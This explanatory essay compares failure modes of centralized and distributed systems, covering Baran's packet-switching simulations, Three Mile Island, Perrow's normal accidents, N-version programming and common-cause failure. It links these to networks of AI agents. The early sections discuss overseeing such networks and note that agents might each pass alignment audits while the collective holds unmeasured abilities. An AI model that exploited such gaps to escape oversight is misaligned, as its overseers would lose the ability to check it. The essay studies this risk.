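# How centralized and distributed systems fail, and what that says about networks of AI agents

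## What it means for a system to fail gracefully

Engineers organise large systems in two broad ways. In a centralized system, one unit performs or coordinates the essential function, so if that unit fails, the whole system stops. A hospital that draws all its power from one generator is an example. In a distributed system, many connected parts share the function, and none is meant to be essential. Power grids, banking systems and large cloud services are closer to distributed, although a few parts of each matter far more than the rest. Both kinds of system have failed badly, and investigators have documented many of the failures in detail.

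A system fails gracefully when the loss is roughly proportional to the fault and everything else keeps working. A power grid fails gracefully if a transformer burns out and one street goes dark, but not if a single line trips and several states lose power. The usual argument for distributing a system is that it keeps failures small, but many connected parts can also bring one another down in ways nobody foresaw, which is the usual worry.

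The same choice between one unit and many may arise for artificial intelligence. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could perform any task humans routinely perform, would arrive as a single system, which its developer could test before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes an alternative called the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which general capability may first appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. An agent here is an AI model that plans, uses software tools and acts over several steps.

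In one example, a group of AI agents produces a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. One agent divides up the job and later combines the results. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures from those documents, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trend.

The argument for expecting this on a larger scale is mostly economic. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised ones, and common protocols let those agents find and hire one another. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, published in 2019, is a precedent in which very advanced capability comes from many task-bound services. Support for the general approach has grown since. *Position* (2026) disputes that scaling a single model is enough to reach AGI, and contrasts the constraints on one large model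 with the efficiency of systems of agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the coordination of many AGI agents as a route to capabilities beyond AGI. These remain arguments, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns future large networks, not today's agents.

Such a network might also be hard to recognise. A developer can run capability tests on a single model, but a patchwork of agents may not come into being at any clear moment, and a better method of assigning tasks could suddenly raise its abilities. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a 2026 paper on economies of autonomous agents, argues that every agent could pass its own alignment audit while the collective had abilities that no audit had measured.

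Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can watch and restrict the exchanges between agents, while the reasoning inside one model is opaque. They also warn that agents may together do harm that nobody could predict from their individual properties, so they propose several layers of safeguards. Engineers' long experience with systems of many interacting parts is relevant to both claims.

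### Four properties behind one word

Before using that experience it helps to take the word "distributed" apart, because it runs together four properties that can vary separately.

- The number of parts. A service may run on one computer or on thousands.
- Coupling, which is how directly and quickly a change in one part forces a change in another. Tight coupling leaves no slack and no time to step in. Loose coupling leaves both.
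- Likeness. Parts may share a design, a supplier or a piece of software, or have little in common. Ten thousand servers with the same operating system also have the same bugs.
- Control. One company may own every part, or each part may have its own owner.

Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin similarly separated three axes in *The Meaning of Decentralization*: how many computers make up a system, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the system behaves as a single object. He regarded the three as largely independent. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) gives the example of mesh networks, in which many small radio stations pass traffic to one another. The stations have no physical centre, yet one internet provider can own most or all of them. The essay mentions a Philadelphia start-up that required its users to watch advertisements.

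A patchwork AGI could combine these properties awkwardly, since it would have many parts that could be both tightly coupled and very similar. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents could exchange information at very high bandwidth, which would permit tight coupling, and that they could be copies of one base model. The paper treats this similarity as an advantage because copies should have fewer conflicting goals, but a reliability engineer would also see that the copies would share weaknesses.

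How a failure starts, spreads and stops depends mainly on how many components a system has, how tightly they are coupled and how alike they are. This discussion focuses on those three factors and covers control only where it changes one of them, as when agents with different owners have no common designer.

### What the arithmetic gives

Adding parts can make a system more or less reliable, depending on whether it needs all of its parts or only some of them to work.

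Reliability engineers measure availability, the percentage of time that a system does its job. *Availability*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, explains how to calculate it for services that depend on one another. A service has a hard dependency on another if an interruption to the second directly interrupts the first. Engineers describe such services as being in series, and their combined availability is the product of their individual availabilities. A service that is available 99.99% of the time and has hard dependencies on two equally available services reaches only about 99.97%. If thirty such services must all work, the figure is 0.9999 to the power of 30, or about 99.7%. One of these services alone would be down for about 52 minutes a year, while the chain of thirty would be down for about 26 hours.

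Parts in parallel can stand in for one another, and their failure probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. If a system needs only one of its three units, and each is out of action 1% of the time, all three are out together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A system of thirty parts in series is about thirty times more likely to fail than a single part, while a system of three parts in parallel is ten thousand times less likely to fail.

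Adding more spares soon stops helping much. *Availability with redundancy*, a section of an older AWS white paper, gives the example of a unit that works 99.5% of the time. With two spares, its expected downtime is about 3.94 seconds a year. Ten spares cost five times as much as two and save less than four more seconds a year.

Spares are easy to miscount. Suppose a service needs ten servers at its busiest hour and has all ten in one zone, a site or group of sites that can go down as a whole. AWS counts ten more servers in another zone as one spare, not ten, because all the servers in a zone can fail together. Five servers in each of three zones give the same protection with fifteen machines instead of twenty. The formula requires independent copies, so copies that fail together add much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

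### The same average loss, differently spread

How gracefully a system fails depends on how much is lost. Availability is less useful for comparing systems in this way because it treats a system as either working or not working.

Suppose one system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and loses 100 units of value when it does. Another system has ten parts, each with a 1% chance of failing and a loss of only 10 units. The expected loss is 1 unit a year in both cases. But if the ten parts fail independently, the second system will usually lose 10 units in a year when something fails, while the first will lose all 100.

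| Loss in the year | One system | Ten independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90.4% |
| 10 | none | 9.1% |
| 20 | none | 0.4% |
| 30 to 90 | none | about 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

The ten parts cause some loss nearly ten times as often as the single system, but they almost never cause a total loss. If every incident requires the same response regardless of size, such as an investigation or a public apology, the single system may be the better choice. If a loss of 100 would be beyond repair, most people would accept many small failures to avoid it. Averages hide this difference, so a comparison of centralized and distributed systems should look at the distribution of loss sizes.

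The right-hand column also assumes that one part's failure stays with that part, which is often untrue. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part overloads, misleads or bankrupts others. Suppose each failure among the ten parts has roughly a one in ten chance of bringing down all the others. The chance of losing everything is then about 1%, the same as for the single system, but the small losses come on top, so the expected loss rises to about 1.9. If every failure spread to all ten, the parts would in effect be in series, and the chance of total loss would be about 9.6%, far higher than the 1% for a single unit.

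Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's book on running large services, shows how this happens in practice with an example of two groups of servers. Group A handles 1,000 requests a second and group B handles another 200. When B fails, the system sends B's requests to A, which now receives 1,200. A's servers run out of memory or processing time, and some crash. The rate of successful answers drops well below 1,000. The service loses more than the sixth of its traffic that B handled, because redirecting B's requests, which was meant to protect users, overloads A.

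Engineers can interrupt this. Group A could turn away the extra 200 requests and keep serving the 1,000 it can handle, a practice known as load shedding. It could also do less work for each request, such as by searching only part of the data, which Google calls graceful degradation. Either way, the loss stays near the size of the original fault. But the chapter warns that code that rarely runs often does not work, and that a complicated fallback can switch on at the wrong moment or create feedback of its own. Google therefore advises regularly running a few servers close to overload so that the fallback keeps working. Engineers have to design and practice graceful failure, because a system does not gain it just by having many parts.

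### Baran's network

The classic argument for distribution comes from the Cold War. Around 1960 Paul Baran was studying how military commanders would communicate after a nuclear attack. He was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *The Beginnings of Packet Switching*, Baran (2002) recalled that RAND's simulations had shown the long-distance telephone system would stop working even though most of its equipment survived, because calls depended on too few switching centres.

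*On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compared three shapes of network. In a centralized network, every station has a link to one central switch, and destroying the switch ends all communication. In a decentralized network, several of these star-shaped networks connect to one another through their central switches. The telephone network had this shape, and a few well-chosen hits could still break it up. In a distributed network, the stations form a mesh like a fishnet, with no centre.

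He used a "redundancy level" to measure how densely a mesh is linked. Level 1 is the smallest number of links that can join all the stations, and level 2 has twice as many. In a large mesh, the level is about equal to the total number of links divided by the number of stations. Because each link joins two stations, a typical station at level 3 has six neighbours.

Baran then simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, giving every station the same probability of destruction and varying that probability from zero to one. His score was the percentage of the original stations that were still standing and connected to the largest surviving group. If an attack destroys half the stations, no network can score above 50%, so he was interested in how much lower the score fell because surviving stations could not reach one another.

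At a redundancy level of about 3, the additional loss was negligible even under very heavy attack, and adding more links helped little. With all stations intact, the network hardly suffered when half of its links were out of service. Splitting such a network in two by aimed attack also took many weapons. If 32 links connected the halves, an attacker whose weapons each had a 50% chance of success would need 288 of them to be more than 90% sure of separating the halves.

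The survival curves also had sharp break points, which people who cite Baran in favour of distribution tend to leave out. Up to a certain level of attack, which depended on the number of links, the mesh failed gracefully, losing little beyond the destroyed stations themselves. Past that level it deteriorated rapidly. An operator who had seen the network absorb several moderate attacks would have had little warning of what a slightly heavier one would do.

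Baran's mesh did well only when messages could take any path that still existed after the attack. In another simulation, he gave each pair of stations three separate paths, fixed in advance, and communication suffered markedly as stations became less reliable. To let messages use whatever paths survived, he proposed cutting them into standard blocks, now called packets, each with a count of how many times it had been passed between stations. Every station could then use the packets that passed through it to estimate the best direction for future traffic, without a central controller. Baran recalled that after half the simulated network was suddenly destroyed, the rest was routing traffic effectively within one second of simulated time.

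All of this was simulated. An earlier, simpler proposal of Baran's did lead to an experimental teletype network. Its one real test was the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, when it "was said to have worked well". Baran later thought a redundancy level of 1.5 was more than sufficient for networks that face only ordinary breakdowns, not attacks.

Two assumptions limit what the study can show about other systems. The first is that damage affects each element more or less independently. In an earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) had stated that a steady increase in spare elements brings an exponential gain in reliability only under this condition. The second is that every station and link in his simulated mesh had enough capacity for whatever traffic came its way, so the loss of one station never overloaded its neighbours and failures could not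 cascade. In a power grid or a busy group of servers, the surviving parts have to take on the load of the failed ones.

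## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

In Baran's simulations a station either worked or did not. Real equipment can also fail while seeming to work, and one fault can make a sound instrument misleading. Both happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where the second of two reactors lost much of its cooling water and over half of its core melted. The reactor was a centralized system, since the rest of its unit could not produce power without it. But the accident resulted from the ways the many connected parts of its cooling equipment affected one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow based a general theory of accidents on the case.

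### The accident

In a reactor of this kind, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, maintains the pressure in the reactor's own cooling system. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the whole cooling system had enough water.

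Shortly after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97% of full power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The probable cause was water that had leaked into the air lines controlling some valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before, and Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had not fixed it.

The automatic protection then worked as designed. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The reactor's water could no longer give up its heat, so it grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6% of the earlier heat, so the core needed continued cooling.

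Three emergency pumps started up to replace the lost feedwater, but none of their water reached the steam generators, because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed. Workers had shut both valves for a routine test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights in the control room, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that this delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the confusion.

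The relief valve did far more damage. It should have closed after 13 seconds, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel indicated only that the electric power used to open the valve was off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, other instruments also gave the staff inadequate or misleading information.

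Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that two large emergency pumps began pouring about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have remained minor. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let the cooling system fill completely with water, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, later told the commission that the rising level had convinced him the system was about to fill. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, he shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

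The system was in fact losing water. At five and a half minutes the pressure was low enough for water in the core to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the core and up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose further as the total amount of water fell. The operators responded to the rising level by draining off more water.

There were other signs of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, water collected in the basement of the containment building, and a little after 5 a.m. the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the shaking would break the pumps or pipes, so they followed their training and turned off all four pumps, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and Craig Faust, the other control room operator, told the commission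 he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Witnesses disagreed about whether the suggestion came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift or from an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, who had asked about the valve by telephone. For reasons the commission could not explain, the operators took almost another hour to turn the emergency pumps back on, and then ran them hard for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. The hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, some of which exploded inside the containment building that afternoon.

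### The interactions nobody had planned for

Each of these faults was manageable alone, but they caused trouble in combination, and the worst combination was the leak and the water-level gauge. Operators expect the level to fall when a cooling system loses water. Here the water was escaping through the top of the pressurizer, the tank whose level they used to judge how much water the whole system held, and steam in the core was pushing that level up. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and found the level high and the pressure low. He told the commission that he had never seen the two readings diverge before. The control room crew had not met this combination either, at work or in simulator training.

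The operators were used to a small leak, and this made the accident worse. The emergency procedures said that a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve meant the valve was open. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for a long time, and the pipe was often at about 198°F on ordinary days. The shift supervisor therefore dismissed a reading of about 230°F as leftover heat, when it was a sign of a larger leak.

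The designers had missed some of these possibilities too. Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, that they had not imagined that pockets of steam could mislead operators, or that the metal around the fuel might react with water. An adviser to Pennsylvania's governor was told that such a reaction would not happen.

Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six possible human, design and mechanical failures. The difference shows that the count depends on what the investigator treats as a separate fault.

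### Linear and complex, loose and tight

Perrow set out his theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies. Most accidents are component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the consequences follow an expected path. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, and the effects spread too fast for anyone to stop them. He calls these accidents "normal" because he thinks they are unavoidable in certain systems, even if they are rare.

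Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, Perrow's term for parts that can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. On an assembly line, interactions are linear, so a breakdown in the middle predictably holds up the stations after it. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in the first can upset the second even though the two are chemically unrelated. Perrow's warning signs include parts that sit close together, parts that share a connection, feedback loops, and instruments that measure a condition indirectly, as the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island did.

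The second property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow one fixed order and cannot be delayed, and the only backups are those the designers thought to build in. In a loosely coupled system, work can wait, people can change the order of the steps, and there is usually another way to reach the goal. A university, for example, can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision months later. When something goes wrong in a loosely coupled system, its staff can also find substitutes that nobody planned, which helps most when the designers did not foresee the failure.

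Perrow treats the two properties as independent and plots them against each other, which gives four groups.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, continuous production of bread or drugs | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, post offices, trade schools | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

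System accidents belong to the top right of the chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, so engineers may be unable to contain a failure that can kill thousands of people, but they can understand what is failing. A university produces surprises all the time and even values them, because it has the slack to absorb them.

Systems can move between groups. Perrow says that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and that air traffic control became more loosely coupled when separation rules and narrow routes helped keep aircraft out of one another's way. He also named systems that might join the dangerous group, including global financial markets and software, and later writers have added AI.

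The theory covers fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow says that the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl reactor fire and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He says the same of the 2011 Fukushima reactor disaster in *Normal Accidents*, a 2012 essay in The Montreal Review.

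### Why another safety device may not help

Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding an alarm, a backup or an automatic shutdown. Perrow objects that each addition is also a new part, with its own faults and its own connections to the rest of the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology safety engineers Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and Nancy Leveson, criticises other parts of his theory but agrees with him on this point. It repeats one of his examples, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, whose builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

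Backups can also change how people behave. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who extended Perrow's theory, argued that workers may neglect a check if they believe someone else is making it, and that managers may use the added safety margin to run a system faster. Dulac and colleagues cite the 1986 Challenger launch as an example of misplaced confidence. The joints in the shuttle's rockets had two rubber seals, and officials approved a launch in cold weather partly because they believed the second seal would hold if the first failed. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

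Safety devices can still be useful on balance. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island would have kept the core covered if the operators had left them alone. Perrow's narrower point is that in a complex system, people can easily calculate the benefit of an added device but not the harm from interactions that nobody has thought of.

### The dilemma of control

The same two properties require opposite ways of running the system. Tight coupling calls for central command. When processes are fast and follow a fixed order, an action in one place quickly changes conditions elsewhere, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. They need to decide in advance what everyone will do, and the others have to carry out those decisions promptly.

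Complex interactions call for decentralized control. When small failures combine in a way that no plan covers, only the people closest to the equipment have a chance of working out what is happening. They need time to investigate and permission to depart from the instructions.

A dam can have central command because its failures follow known paths, so the plan for handling them will probably work. A university can leave decisions to its departments because a bad decision does not spread quickly. An assembly line can work either way. A nuclear plant needs both central command and local decisions, but according to Perrow it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralized and decentralized at the same time.

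At Three Mile Island the operators had authority over the pumps, but they used it to follow a rule that others had written for ordinary conditions. Following the rule prevented the damage it was meant to prevent but caused much worse damage. Letting operators improvise would not have been an obvious remedy, since an operator who ignores the rules when events are moving fast may be wrong, and the effects of the mistake could spread before anyone noticed. Perrow found that risky systems are usually too centralized, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers. But he also accepted that immediate central responses had advantages, and he saw no clear solution short of massive and inefficient redesign.

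This dilemma concerns authority inside one system. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow turned to how much a failure can destroy. He argues that organisations, including governments, will never prevent every disaster, whether a hurricane, an industrial accident or a terrorist attack, so societies should shrink the targets, for example by storing less poisonous gas in one place. This would limit the largest possible loss even if accidents stayed as frequent, much as ten small systems that fail independently are less likely to cause a total loss than one large one.

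### The high reliability objection

From the late 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karl Weick, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called high reliability organisations, which seemed to manage dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their main cases were aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. If these systems are complex and tightly coupled, as the researchers believed, then serious accidents are not inevitable in such systems.

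*High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on a philosopher's blog, lists the practices the school recommends, including independent channels of communication, constant training, learning from near misses, and authority for those closest to a danger. In answer to Perrow's dilemma, Weick argued that an organization can be both centralized and decentralized if it first trains everyone in the same goals and responses, so that people act consistently without orders. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini pointed out that an aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may abort a landing.

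Dulac and colleagues reply that the school studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct their mistakes. In peacetime, a carrier can delay landings or divert aircraft, so both systems have slack. La Porte and Consolini themselves had written that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, which rules out interactive complexity by definition. The sailor can also stop a landing but cannot order one. That is a good design for local authority, but it works because stopping a landing is nearly always safe, whereas stopping the pumps at Three Mile Island was harmful.

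They also question how reliable these organisations are. Roberts defined a high reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any hazardous business still operating would meet this definition, because one can imagine a disaster at any moment of its operation. Aircraft carriers have a relatively high accident rate per landing.

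In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and asked which of the two theories explained each one better. According to Perrow, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. The organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made matters worse, and they put their own interests above safety. None of the incidents led to a nuclear war, which is some evidence for high reliability theory. How strong that evidence is depends on whether good practice or luck kept the near misses from becoming worse, and accident reports seldom show which.

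### Can anyone test the theory?

Dulac and colleagues' defence of Perrow exposes a weakness in his theory. Perrow's article lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Dulac and colleagues say that traffic control is neither. If critics and supporters can reclassify a system once they know its safety record, that record cannot count as evidence against the theory.

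In the late 1990s, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow had not defined complexity and coupling clearly enough to measure them, and that the theory applied to only a small class of accidents. He later re-examined Three Mile Island and concluded that management failures had caused it, particularly failures to pass on information, and that it was not a normal accident. A good deal of evidence supports him. The company had left a recurring leak unrepaired, and the operators had grown used to a pipe that ran hot. Even Perrow says that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, although his ideal case of a normal accident is one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong.

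Perrow replies that better management would only have postponed the accident. This is hard to test, because almost any safety record is consistent with an accident that is inevitable but very rare. Comparing many similar plants is more useful. Perrow cites work by Frederick Wolf and Berniker (1999), who devised measures of complexity and coupling for the petroleum industry and, by his account, found support for the theory. Such a result can show that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents than others, but not that any plant is bound to have one. The practical advice depends only on the difference in accident rates.

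### Reliable parts in an unsafe whole

Leveson's objection is more fundamental than the others, because she thinks both schools misunderstand what an accident is. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system, which can be unsafe even when every part is reliable.

Dulac and colleagues give the example of Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. Its legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its engineers had been told it should, and shut down the engines too early, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked, so a spare copy of either would not have prevented the crash. Conversely, an operator who breaks a dangerous rule to prevent an accident is unreliable, strictly speaking, but makes the system safer.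 The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, did what their training required.

This corrects Perrow, who seems to have assumed that an accident always starts with the failure of a component. It also extends his theory to unplanned interactions that are dangerous even when nothing has broken. Dulac and colleagues are more optimistic than he was about prevention. They say that he considered only redundancy, and that engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Some protections also work whatever the cause of an accident, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks. The criticism is not quite fair, because Perrow did recommend simpler, more loosely coupled designs. He doubted that owners would pay for them, while Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can usually meet the same basic goals.

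### When splitting a system helps

Perrow's two properties also give a way to judge any plan to divide a system. The number of parts makes no difference by itself, but the division should reduce system accidents if it loosens the coupling and does not add interactions that operators cannot see.

Suppose the owner of the chemical plant, where the first process heats the second, sells the second process to another company but leaves the heating pipe in place. A fault in the first process still reaches the second as quickly as before, but each company's control room now has only half of the instruments, so an unexpected interaction is harder to understand. If the owner instead removes the pipe and gives the second process its own boiler, faults can no longer travel that way, but this looser coupling makes the plant burn more fuel. Perrow's *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*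 (1999) recommends the second kind of split, with monitored links between the units, and accepts that it will be less efficient. Perrow would also move the pools that hold spent nuclear fuel away from the reactors, since no engineering reason requires them to be there.

The sinking of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 shows the danger of dividing authority over decisions that still affect one another. Dulac and colleagues cite an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who traced the sinking to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision may have been reasonable from its makers' point of view, but none of them knew how their choices affected the others.

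Perrow became somewhat more optimistic about large networks after the year 2000. Many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers had feared that failures would spread when the date changed. Many systems did fail, including cash machines and power plants, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow concluded that his theory fits single systems with fixed connections, and that such systems may be only loosely coupled to one another. He contrasted an engineered grid with a "web" of overlapping relationships, in which people find unplanned routes around a failure. However, organisations had spent years repairing their software and were watching closely for trouble that night, which weakens the evidence for the web.

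## Independent copies that fail together

Programmers had taken the same shortcut, the two-digit year, in thousands of separate systems, so systems that never exchanged data could have failed on the same night. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share a defect, design, supplier or input. In a cascade, by contrast, the failure of one part brings down the next.

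Redundancy relies on copies failing independently. Physical spares often come close to this because they wear out at different times. But a design flaw is in every copy from the start, so a condition that exposes it in one copy will expose it in the others too.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Running three copies of one program gives no protection against its mistakes. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several people or teams write the program separately from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter picks the answer that most of them give. If people who work separately make different mistakes, the correct versions will outvote the faulty one.

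Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Nancy Leveson is the safety engineer who later criticised both Perrow and the high reliability school. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile defence system. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

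The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the right answers for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been tested on several million cases.

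Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

These rates give the number of inputs on which two or more versions would fail if their failures were independent. The probability that none fails on a given input is the product of the 27 success probabilities. Subtracting this and the probability that exactly one fails from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the result at 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Three or more versions failed on 704 of those inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

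Some of the shared faults were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Similar teaching is also unlikely to explain the faults, because every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart.

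### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Two NASA researchers had already shown mathematically why separate work need not lead to separate failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of that population whose program would fail on x. If two programmers come from the population at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all the inputs that the program will meet gives

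P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so in practice two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

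A small variance in difficulty across inputs can make programs fail together much more often. Suppose a typical program fails on one input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, two independently written programs fail together on one input in a million. Now suppose that 99% of inputs cause no failures, and that each of the rest causes a tenth of all programs to fail. A typical program still fails on one input in 1,000, but two programs now fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

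The programmers in this model don't copy from or influence each other. They make mistakes in the same places because those places are difficult, and Knight and Leveson's students did give surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest. The model also implies that on an input where more than half of the population of programs fail, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program, and adding more versions makes this worse.

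### What the voting still gained

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, disputed the experiment for years. They said that its student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six versions in six programming languages, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

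Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the vote fails whether or not the faults are identical. The UCLA study had not tested for independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ.

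Better evidence came from a NASA experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and Kelly took part. These versions did not fail independently either. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of the joint failures.

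Voting still helped. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, their average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three versions that voted failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. In the NASA experiment, groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single versions. In Kelly's earlier experiment, the failure rate fell only from 27% to 20%, though the inputs may have been unusually difficult.

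These figures don't show whether several versions are worth their cost. Three versions cost roughly three times as much to write as one, and the same money could have paid for more testing of a single version. Eight of the 27 programs did better than the typical voting group, but nobody could have identified them in advance.

Some engineers use a second version of a program only to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs stay too far apart, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. Swedish railways turned the signals red when two programs disagreed. This method works where stopping is safe, and it misses an error only when both programs are wrong in much the same way.

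### The beta-factor

Engineers often use the beta-factor, β, to include common causes in their calculations without listing every possible one. β is the share of a unit's failures that hit all the copies at once. The remaining failures are independent.

If three units are each down 1% of the time and β is 5%, the chance that a common cause disables all three is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. The chance that all three fail separately is 0.0095 × 0.0095 × 0.0095, less than one in a million, which hardly changes the total. The same calculation for other numbers of units shows how quickly spares stop helping.

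| Units | All out together, if independent | All out together, with β at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 2,000 |

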